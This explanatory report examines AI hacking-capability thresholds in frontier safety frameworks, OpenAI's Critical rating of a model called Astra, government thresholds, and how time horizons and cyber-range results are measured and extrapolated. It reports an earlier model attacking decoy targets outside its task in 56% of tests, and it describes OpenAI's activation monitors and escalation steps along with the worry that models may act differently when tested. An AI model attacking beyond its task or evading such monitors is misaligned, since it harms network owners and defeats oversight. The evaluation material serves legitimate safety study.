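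Several of the thresholds don't specify the attacker's skill level, which makes them hard to test. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is more precise. A model meets it if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, people with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A researcher could recruit such people, give only some of them the model, and compare the results on a safe substitute task. For hacking, a tester first has to decide whether the person using the model is a beginner or a professional, and that choice could determine whether the model meets the threshold.

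OpenAI's emphasis on automation creates another gap. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. Google DeepMind's and Amazon's thresholds would cover that case, because they refer to uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools otherwise available. But uplift depends on the baseline. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, so the same model gives less uplift as public tools improve. A new model could stay below the threshold even though attacks had become much easier overall.

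OpenAI's 2021 baseline mostly avoids this problem, but the company can still relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### Where critical infrastructure appears

Among the frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compared, those from Microsoft and Magic, a smaller AI developer, mention critical infrastructure in the threshold itself. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful uplift to low- or medium-skilled attackers in highly disruptive attacks, "including on critical infrastructure". Magic sets two relevant conditions. One is that the model cuts the cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold for a malicious expert. The other is that an attacker with the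 skills of a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking it after three months and $1 million of computing.

xAI mentions infrastructure when it describes the harm it wants to prevent: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. In January 2026, however, it had no capability threshold for hacking and relied on its models refusing harmful requests.

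OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "critical systems" without saying which systems count. The accompanying description of the risk mentions industrial systems, so power plants and waterworks are probably included, but a widely used web browser could also count. The thresholds from Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta don't mention infrastructure. An attack on a power grid could cause harm "at severe scale", as Google DeepMind's threshold requires. Meta's first threshold describes a corporate network and might not cover the machinery behind that network.

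Anthropic addresses infrastructure separately from its thresholds. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names hospitals and the energy grid as systems that need protection. The company also restricts particular uses. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests on Anthropic's Fable 5 model should block cyber-physical sabotage. These restrictions apply regardless of the model's ability, so they give forecasters no event to predict.

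The omission matters because infrastructure is often poorly defended. A threshold that requires success against hardened targets measures how difficult an attack is, and the most harmful attacks may not be the most difficult. An old control system at a small water utility could be easier to break into than a modern browser, and a break-in could do much more harm. Waiting until a model reaches Critical to worry about infrastructure could therefore be too late, though OpenAI's High threshold might cover such an attack through its condition on vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

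### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

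The company began to act before making a formal designation. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies test the model. This fits OpenAI's statement in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

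OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the monitoring works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so crossing a threshold of this kind can be expensive.

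OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold alone does not explain these delays. The company started the two-week pause in response to the break-in.

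On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was part of the evidence, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it rebuilt the benchmark with 20 newer serious vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On the new version, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and it also found and used two zero-days.

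Experts then directed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it linked several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of ability to find and exploit zero-days, which is closer to the Critical threshold than any score on known vulnerabilities. But it doesn't clearly satisfy the whole definition. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described results on two products. Browsers and operating systems run on enormous numbers of machines, which is a reasonable argument for reading "many" generously, but OpenAI cited no test on an industrial control system. The definition also requires exploits "without human intervention", while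 OpenAI claimed in its summary only that no person had to guide each step. Irregular also found in independent tests that Astra's skills did not extend to fully hardened targets. The designation looks like a cautious reading of the threshold, which is sensible when missing a dangerous model would do more harm than restricting a safe one.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users would get a more restricted version, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky would have a wider range of requests refused. A monitor could also interrupt a task that looked unauthorised. OpenAI warned that these measures would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security.

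Restricting users doesn't stop a model from attacking on its own, so OpenAI also tested Astra's behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face break-in and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the tests were OpenAI's own, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently in real use.

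It is less clear whether OpenAI honoured its commitment to halt development. It delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it set its new requirements. If the commitment applied only once OpenAI had confirmed a Critical rating, the company could argue that the requirements were in place by then. If it applied as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out that rating, the halt was only partial. The September announcement described many safeguards but no published standard for judging whether they were sufficient.

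In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI still applied the April 2025 definition to Astra. By November the company had added checks that don't depend on a single threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

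### Thresholds set or required by governments

In the United States, Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a threshold that the government applies itself. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former intelligence official, the order tells the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to use classified tests to determine when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release, but they can refuse.

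Developers can't train models on classified tests, deliberately or by accident, as they can on public benchmarks. Keeping the tests classified also avoids showing attackers which abilities worry the government most. However, outsiders can't check the threshold or write a good forecast question about it, since they may never learn that a model has crossed it. The 30 days are also short, given that OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a designation, even though it was testing its own model.

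The order addresses infrastructure more directly than most company thresholds do, although it does so by supporting defenders. It promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching vulnerabilities.

The European Union mostly requires companies to define their own thresholds. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must send the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

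The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of the document it prepared under the Code, divides hacking ability into three tiers. The second closely follows the High threshold but adds that the model must give substantial uplift to a particular kind of attacker, "small organizations". The third repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

Such a framework would become a forecast if it had to include an estimate of when a model will reach the next tier. OpenAI's public summary doesn't make clear whether the Code requires this, and the part that defines the tiers gives no dates. Any estimates in the fuller document sent to the AI Office might not become public.

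California also requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. This may give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since it is easier to prove that a company ignored a stated test score than that it misapplied the word "meaningful".

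### Should thresholds use numbers?

Vague wording is the most common criticism of these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on setting quantitative thresholds for risk. None scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The study covered written commitments in older versions of the frameworks, so it doesn't show how carefully companies act in practice.

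Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", because a company can change what they mean as its models improve. They also criticise thresholds for sorting models into risky and safe when the evidence supports only a probability. OpenAI's documents add to the suspicion that companies don't calculate their thresholds from the harm they want to prevent. Its *Preparedness Framework* concerns harm on the scale of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet both define the top level of hacking ability in essentially the same way. If OpenAI had started from the size of the harm, the much smaller figures should have led to a lower threshold.

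The usual reply is that fixed scores go out of date, and there is good evidence for this. Scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% to 76% in about three months, so a threshold of 50% would have gone from distant to obsolete in that time. Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, and contamination made even that score doubtful. Anthropic takes a similar view in its current policy, saying that it can't specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

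Anthropic has also had trouble predicting how close its models were to a threshold. Its first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin set so that tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. In 2024 the company said that its methods couldn't confidently predict the buffer and that it had relied partly on rough predictions. Anthropic (2026) reported a related difficulty in February, saying that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

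Scores go stale, which is a reason to renew the tests but doesn't justify having no numerical thresholds. A company could commit in advance to a rule such as "investigate any model that exploits half of the serious vulnerabilities disclosed in the last three months". The threshold would stay at half while the set of vulnerabilities changed. OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench already works much like this. The difficulty would still drift as developers fixed the easier flaws, but far less than on a benchmark whose answers are public.

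Companies can also set numerical thresholds for the work an attacker has to do, such as Magic's tenfold reduction in cost. Meta uses vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts an average of at least a month to find. These thresholds should last longer than ones tied to a particular benchmark, but they are harder to measure. Showing a tenfold reduction, for example, requires knowing what the attack would have cost without the model. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks. The company later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could find no published reason.

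Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the single cut-off with a Bayesian network, a model of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on others. One variable might be the quality of the malicious code that an AI system writes. The network updates the probability of harm as test results arrive, so the estimate does not depend on any single score. The method makes assumptions visible, but experts would have to supply many of the probabilities because data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce.

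The Astra decision suggests that scores are most useful for deciding when to investigate a model more closely. A score on known vulnerabilities couldn't have shown that the model met a definition based on unknown ones, and the expert-led attacks were more informative. OpenAI's framework already combines scores with judgement in this way. Its weakness is that outsiders can't see the indicative scores, and the September announcement didn't specify what score would have prompted further investigation.

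This secrecy also makes forecasting harder. To predict whether OpenAI will rate a model as Critical, forecasters must predict both what the model can do and how the company will interpret its own wording. OpenAI can also change the scale, as it did in April 2025 when it dropped the ratings "low" and "medium". The Metaculus question on whether one of its systems would reach medium cybersecurity risk or higher covered that same year.

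## How is growth in hacking ability measured and extrapolated?

A percentage score is a poor guide to when a model will cross a threshold, because it stops rising once models solve the whole test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) pointed out that this happens sooner with each new test, and that scores on different tests are hard to compare. It proposed measuring a model's time horizon instead, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model can complete it at a stated success rate. Two groups have since applied the method to hacking. Forecasters can extend the trend in these results to estimate when a model will cross a threshold, but the estimated date depends heavily on how the testers measured the time horizon.

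### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results a computer can check. For most of the tasks, METR hires human experts and times their attempts, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow expert less influence than an ordinary average would. If three experts need 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7.

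Counting only successful attempts may make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the experts who gave up would probably have taken the longest.

Next, the models attempt the same tasks. METR runs each model around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

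P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t. The 50% horizon is h, because P(h) = 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a large b, the model does well up to a certain length and then fails almost all longer tasks, while with a small b its success declines gradually.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, P(t) has to equal 0.8, so

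1 + (t/h)^b = 1/0.8 = 1.25

(t/h)^b = 1/4

t = h(1/4)^(1/b)

If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In practice the gap can be wider. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio is about 5.5, so b is about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

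A time horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model runs. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, but to place Zero Energy on a time-horizon chart, AISI would have to know how long human experts need to solve it.

### From horizons to a date

To find a trend, researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. The doubling time, D, is the time in which the horizon doubles on that curve. If the horizon is H0 now, then after T months it will be

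H = H0 × 2^(T/D)

and the time until it reaches a target H* is

T = D log₂(H*/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and each doubling takes D months. The calculation treats D as constant, but D has changed a good deal so far.

METR's software series is the longest-running example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later data confirmed the acceleration. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a doubling time of 4.2 months based on METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

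Kinniment and colleagues updated the series in November 2026. The new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

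The update also showed where the trend doesn't apply. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast exponential growth is in tasks with checkable answers. Much of hacking consists of such tasks, so a software trend is a more reasonable comparison for hacking than for work like choosing a research direction.

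### Lyptus Research's hacking series

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists the seven existing benchmarks it studied. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the range of human times for each:

| Benchmark | Task | Time people need |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Enter short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
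| NL2Bash | Turn plain-language requests into terminal commands | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Capture-the-flag exercises from the PicoCTF contest | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU-CTF | Capture-the-flag exercises from the CSAW contest | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag exercises from professional contests | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVEBench | Reproduce attacks on publicly known vulnerabilities | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
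| CyberGym | Trigger memory flaws in software | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human times. Lyptus Research advertised for them in *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, which offered paid, short-term work matched to each person's skills.

It is hard to get good measurements of how long hacking tasks take humans. An earlier attempt to measure the same growth, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied partly on "first blood" times from contests, the time the fastest team took to solve a problem. A typical expert working alone would need longer. The researcher acknowledged that using these times could help explain why the resulting horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

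Lyptus tested models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, and both were above both trend lines. The models had a budget of two million tokens per task, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

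The slower doubling time depends on very old models. According to The Decoder, the horizon grew from 30 seconds to roughly three hours between GPT-2 and the newest models, which is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one about every 9.8 months. But the tasks that take people 30 seconds are terminal commands, while the tasks that take hours involve finding and exploiting flaws, so the early part of the trend measures a different skill from the later part. Clark lists only three models from before 2024, so their results strongly affect the long-run trend.

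The 5.7-month figure is therefore the better guide to recent progress in hacking, although it covers only about two years. It has a milder form of the same problem, because a model's horizon can lengthen when it learns a new technique, even if it gets no better at long tasks.

### AISI's series and its revisions

AISI uses its own narrow hacking tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking websites. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple agent scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The published horizons are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

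In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

By a rough calculation, progress has outpaced the older estimates by well over a year. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's release, a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours around the end of 2028 with an 8-month doubling time, or around August 2027 with a 4.7-month one. But Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, and six tasks are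 a small sample, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large.

AISI checked whether its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn. The resulting estimates ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the original estimate was a stable description of the models available at the time. Forecasters need to know whether the next model will follow the same trend, which this check couldn't show.

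On 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said it had no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI's statement supports expecting rapid growth to continue, but it doesn't provide a new doubling time.

The main series differ in almost every part of the method:

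| Series | Human times | Tokens per task | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, 2025 paper | Mostly from timed experts | | 50% | 7 months since 2019 |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Mostly from timed experts | | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
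| AISI, hacking | Over a third from timed experts, the rest estimated | 2.5 million | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024; earlier estimate 8 months |

The recent figures for hacking and software are similar, which is some evidence that hacking isn't an isolated case. But the series aren't fully independent, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and all three organisations test many of the same models.

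### How far away is a 40-hour task?

Suppose someone wants to know when a model will have a 50% chance of completing a hacking task that takes an expert 40 hours. Starting from GPT-5.3 Codex's 3.1 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(40 / 3.1) ≈ 3.7 times

This takes about 21 months if the doubling time is 5.7 months, and about 36 months if it is 9.8 months. Counting from the model's release in February 2026, that would be November 2027 or February 2029.

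The starting point is just as uncertain. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the budget from two million to ten million tokens. Starting from 10.5 hours, reaching the threshold would take only 1.9 doublings, or about 11 months at the faster rate, which gives a date of January 2027.

The 10.5-hour figure needs some caution. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed with the smaller budget, so part of the improvement may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. The figure is also extrapolated from the fitted curve, since the longest task in the study took humans 6.8 hours.

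Newer models have overtaken this starting point, so none of the three dates is a current forecast. The example only shows how sensitive such dates are to the inputs. Even open-weight models have caught up with the starting point. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks in AISI's tests. In the Lyptus study, Opus 4.6 had almost the same horizon as GPT-5.3 Codex.

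The formula can also convert other errors into months. If the starting horizon is wrong by some factor k, the date moves by D log₂(k). For instance, METR found a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut sounds serious, but in the 40-hour example it would delay the date by less than two months. Other changes matter more:

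| Change to the 21-month calculation | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| The starting horizon is 20% shorter | About 2 months later |
| Experts really need half the recorded time | About 6 months later |
| The budget rises from 2 million to 10 million tokens | About 10 months earlier |
| The target is 80% success, with b = 0.8 | About 14 months later |
| The doubling time is 9.8 months | About 15 months later |

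The date also depends on the choice of 40 hours. Nobody has shown how many hours of expert work OpenAI's Critical threshold corresponds to. If it were 160 hours, the date would be 11 months later.

### Why 50% and 80% horizons answer different questions

The row for 80% success follows from the logistic curve. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/b), or 2/b doublings, so it reaches any given length 2D/b months later. With D = 5.7 and b = 0.8, the delay is about 14 months. This assumes that b stays constant as models improve. AISI's November estimate partly supports this assumption, because the doubling time was the same at both success rates.

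The success rate that matters depends on the attack. Someone searching for a flaw in a program on their own computer can let a model try as many times as they can afford. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. On the curve for GPT-5, the horizon would be about 34 hours for 10% success, compared with 25 minutes for 80%. The 34-hour figure is only a rough guide, because it extends the curve far beyond the range where the model usually succeeds. Still, it shows that a short 80% horizon shouldn't reassure anyone about attacks that are cheap to repeat.

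A failed attempt inside someone else's network may alert the defenders and end the operation, so reliability matters much more there. Even an 80% success rate may be too low.

### What larger token budgets do to the trend

Testers limit tokens to control costs and to treat every model equally. Until recently the limits made little difference, because models got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found that this began to change in November 2025. In hacking tests, recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved some tasks for the first time.

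*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect more systematically at AISI. Its hacking results cover ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It could submit answers up to a very high limit and received feedback on whether each was correct. When its working record grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. About 8% of the hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

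Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a budget limit affects the measured trend as well as the individual horizons. If the limit holds back a new model but not an old one, the difference between them looks smaller than it is, and progress appears slower.

The Lyptus figures illustrate how large the effect might be. At a 5.7-month doubling time, the horizon doubles about 2.1 times in a year. Raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens added about 1.8 doublings for GPT-5.3 Codex. If a model from a year earlier would have gained nothing from the larger budget, the year's progress at that budget would be 3.9 doublings, and the doubling time about 3.1 months. This is an extreme case, since the older model would probably have gained something. But it shows why the 11-month calculation, which combines a starting point measured with ten million tokens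 and a doubling time measured with two million, may underestimate the pace of progress as well as overestimate it.

Raising the limit for each new generation would make the trend reflect higher spending as well as better models. A fixed limit is useful for measuring what an attacker with little money can do, but to measure what a well-funded attacker can do, testers have to keep raising the budget until the results stop improving. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets.

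The limits in the two hacking series are far below what a determined attacker could afford. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. AISI's limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run after about 3% of its tokens.

Long tasks also need disproportionately many tokens. AISI compared human working time with token use on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, it found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. If this pattern held, no model could finish a 40-hour task with two million tokens, however skilled it was. Extrapolating to 40 hours at that limit therefore assumes that models will also come to need far fewer tokens for the same task. They will probably need somewhat fewer, but a forecaster should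 state the assumption.

### Where the tests run out of difficulty

The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the limit of its ability with a logistic curve. For example, if six different tasks take ten hours each and the curve has b = 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would solve all six, with one attempt at each, about 7% of the time. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would do so 41% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours 86% of the time. A perfect result therefore makes a 20-hour horizon unlikely but does little to distinguish 100 hours from 1,000.

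This happened with Mythos Preview, which solved all six long tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time without it. The limit makes models look weaker, but AISI says that without it, success rates would be too high to calculate horizons.

AISI estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws 1,000 random samples from its tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon for each sample and reports the spread. The ranges for the newest models were very wide at the upper end. A bootstrap can show how much the result depends on which of the existing tasks are in the sample, but it can't correct for something that affects every sample, such as the token limit or the lack of any task longer than 12 hours.

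Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. AISI has only a few timed attempts at its six longest tasks, so one unusually fast or slow expert can change a task's recorded length considerably. If all the recorded times were too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the errors were proportionally larger for long tasks, they would distort the doubling time as well.

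METR has had similar trouble with its software tasks. It reported in March 2026 that as models solved more of them, the results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. For example, fixing the regularisation mistake shortened the horizons of recent models more than it changed those of older ones. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Having three experts attempt a 40-hour task takes three weeks of skilled labour, and if they all fail, there is no successful time to record.

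### What a horizon leaves out about defended systems

Lyptus and AISI tested models on tasks with no active defenders. On a defended network, an attacker also has to avoid detection, and task length is a poor measure of how hard that is. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step of a 32-step attack. An attacker who never makes a technical mistake would still finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32). A model with a longer time horizon might make fewer technical mistakes, but its steps could be just as noticeable.

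GPT-5.3 Codex illustrates the gap between solving tasks and carrying out an operation. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it did well on well-defined tasks but was weak at long-term planning and reasoning about evasion. It completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations. Its 3.1-hour horizon came mostly from the kind of task it was good at. Later models have done much better on simulated networks, but a horizon based on short, separate tasks wouldn't have predicted when that would happen.

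The people who write hacking exercises usually make sure that a skilled contestant can solve them, but a well-maintained system may have no flaw that an attacker can find even in 400 hours. The time horizon also can't be converted into a chance of breaking into a particular company, because that depends on how quickly the company installs patches and how its staff have set up the network. An attacker targeting an industrial control system may need to understand the physical process as well as the software, and none of the seven benchmarks in the Lyptus study tests knowledge of the physical process.

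A similar argument applies to work outside security. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a blog post from November 2026, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. It finds that the length of real research tasks that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. The post attributes much of the gap to real work being messy. Research inside one company may be a poor model for hacking, where success is often easier to check, but real networks are also messy.

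Some of the missing factors would make AI more dangerous than its horizon suggests. AISI and Lyptus measured models working alone, but an attacker can guide a model and take over when it gets stuck. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that people without security expertise can now solve capture-the-flag challenges that had defeated most participants using chatbots from August 2025. But RAND also points out that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone leave out. If defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws first, the horizon could keep doubling without successful break-ins becoming more common.

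## How are attacks on networks and critical infrastructure tested and tracked?

Evaluators measure hacking ability by letting models attack simulated networks and industrial plants. They study banned accounts, investigations of break-ins and databases of incidents to learn what attackers do in practice. Tests on company networks have become much more realistic, but there is still little evidence about power, water and other industrial systems.

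### From single exercises to whole networks

AISI has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it began by questioning chatbots, then used capture-the-flag exercises and later built cyber ranges, because its tests kept becoming too easy for models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Other tests have also become easier for models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in success rates on capture-the-flag benchmarks from 6% to over 75% within twenty months.

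Single exercises also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. An intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines and recover when something fails. On a range, evaluators can track progress by counting the steps a model completes, even before any model finishes the whole attack.

Long sequences demand great reliability. If a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time, and the steps are independent and equally hard, its chance of success at each step is

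0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

or 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can often retry, so this is only an illustration.

AISI has published results for three ranges:

| Range | What it simulates | Defences and starting point | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network, attacked in 32 steps | No active defences; the model starts with access to the network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
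| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, attacked in 7 steps | No active defences; the model starts with access to the network | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April 2026, 3 of 10 with a newer version |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | Automated protection but no security team; more initial access than AISI intended | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

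### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

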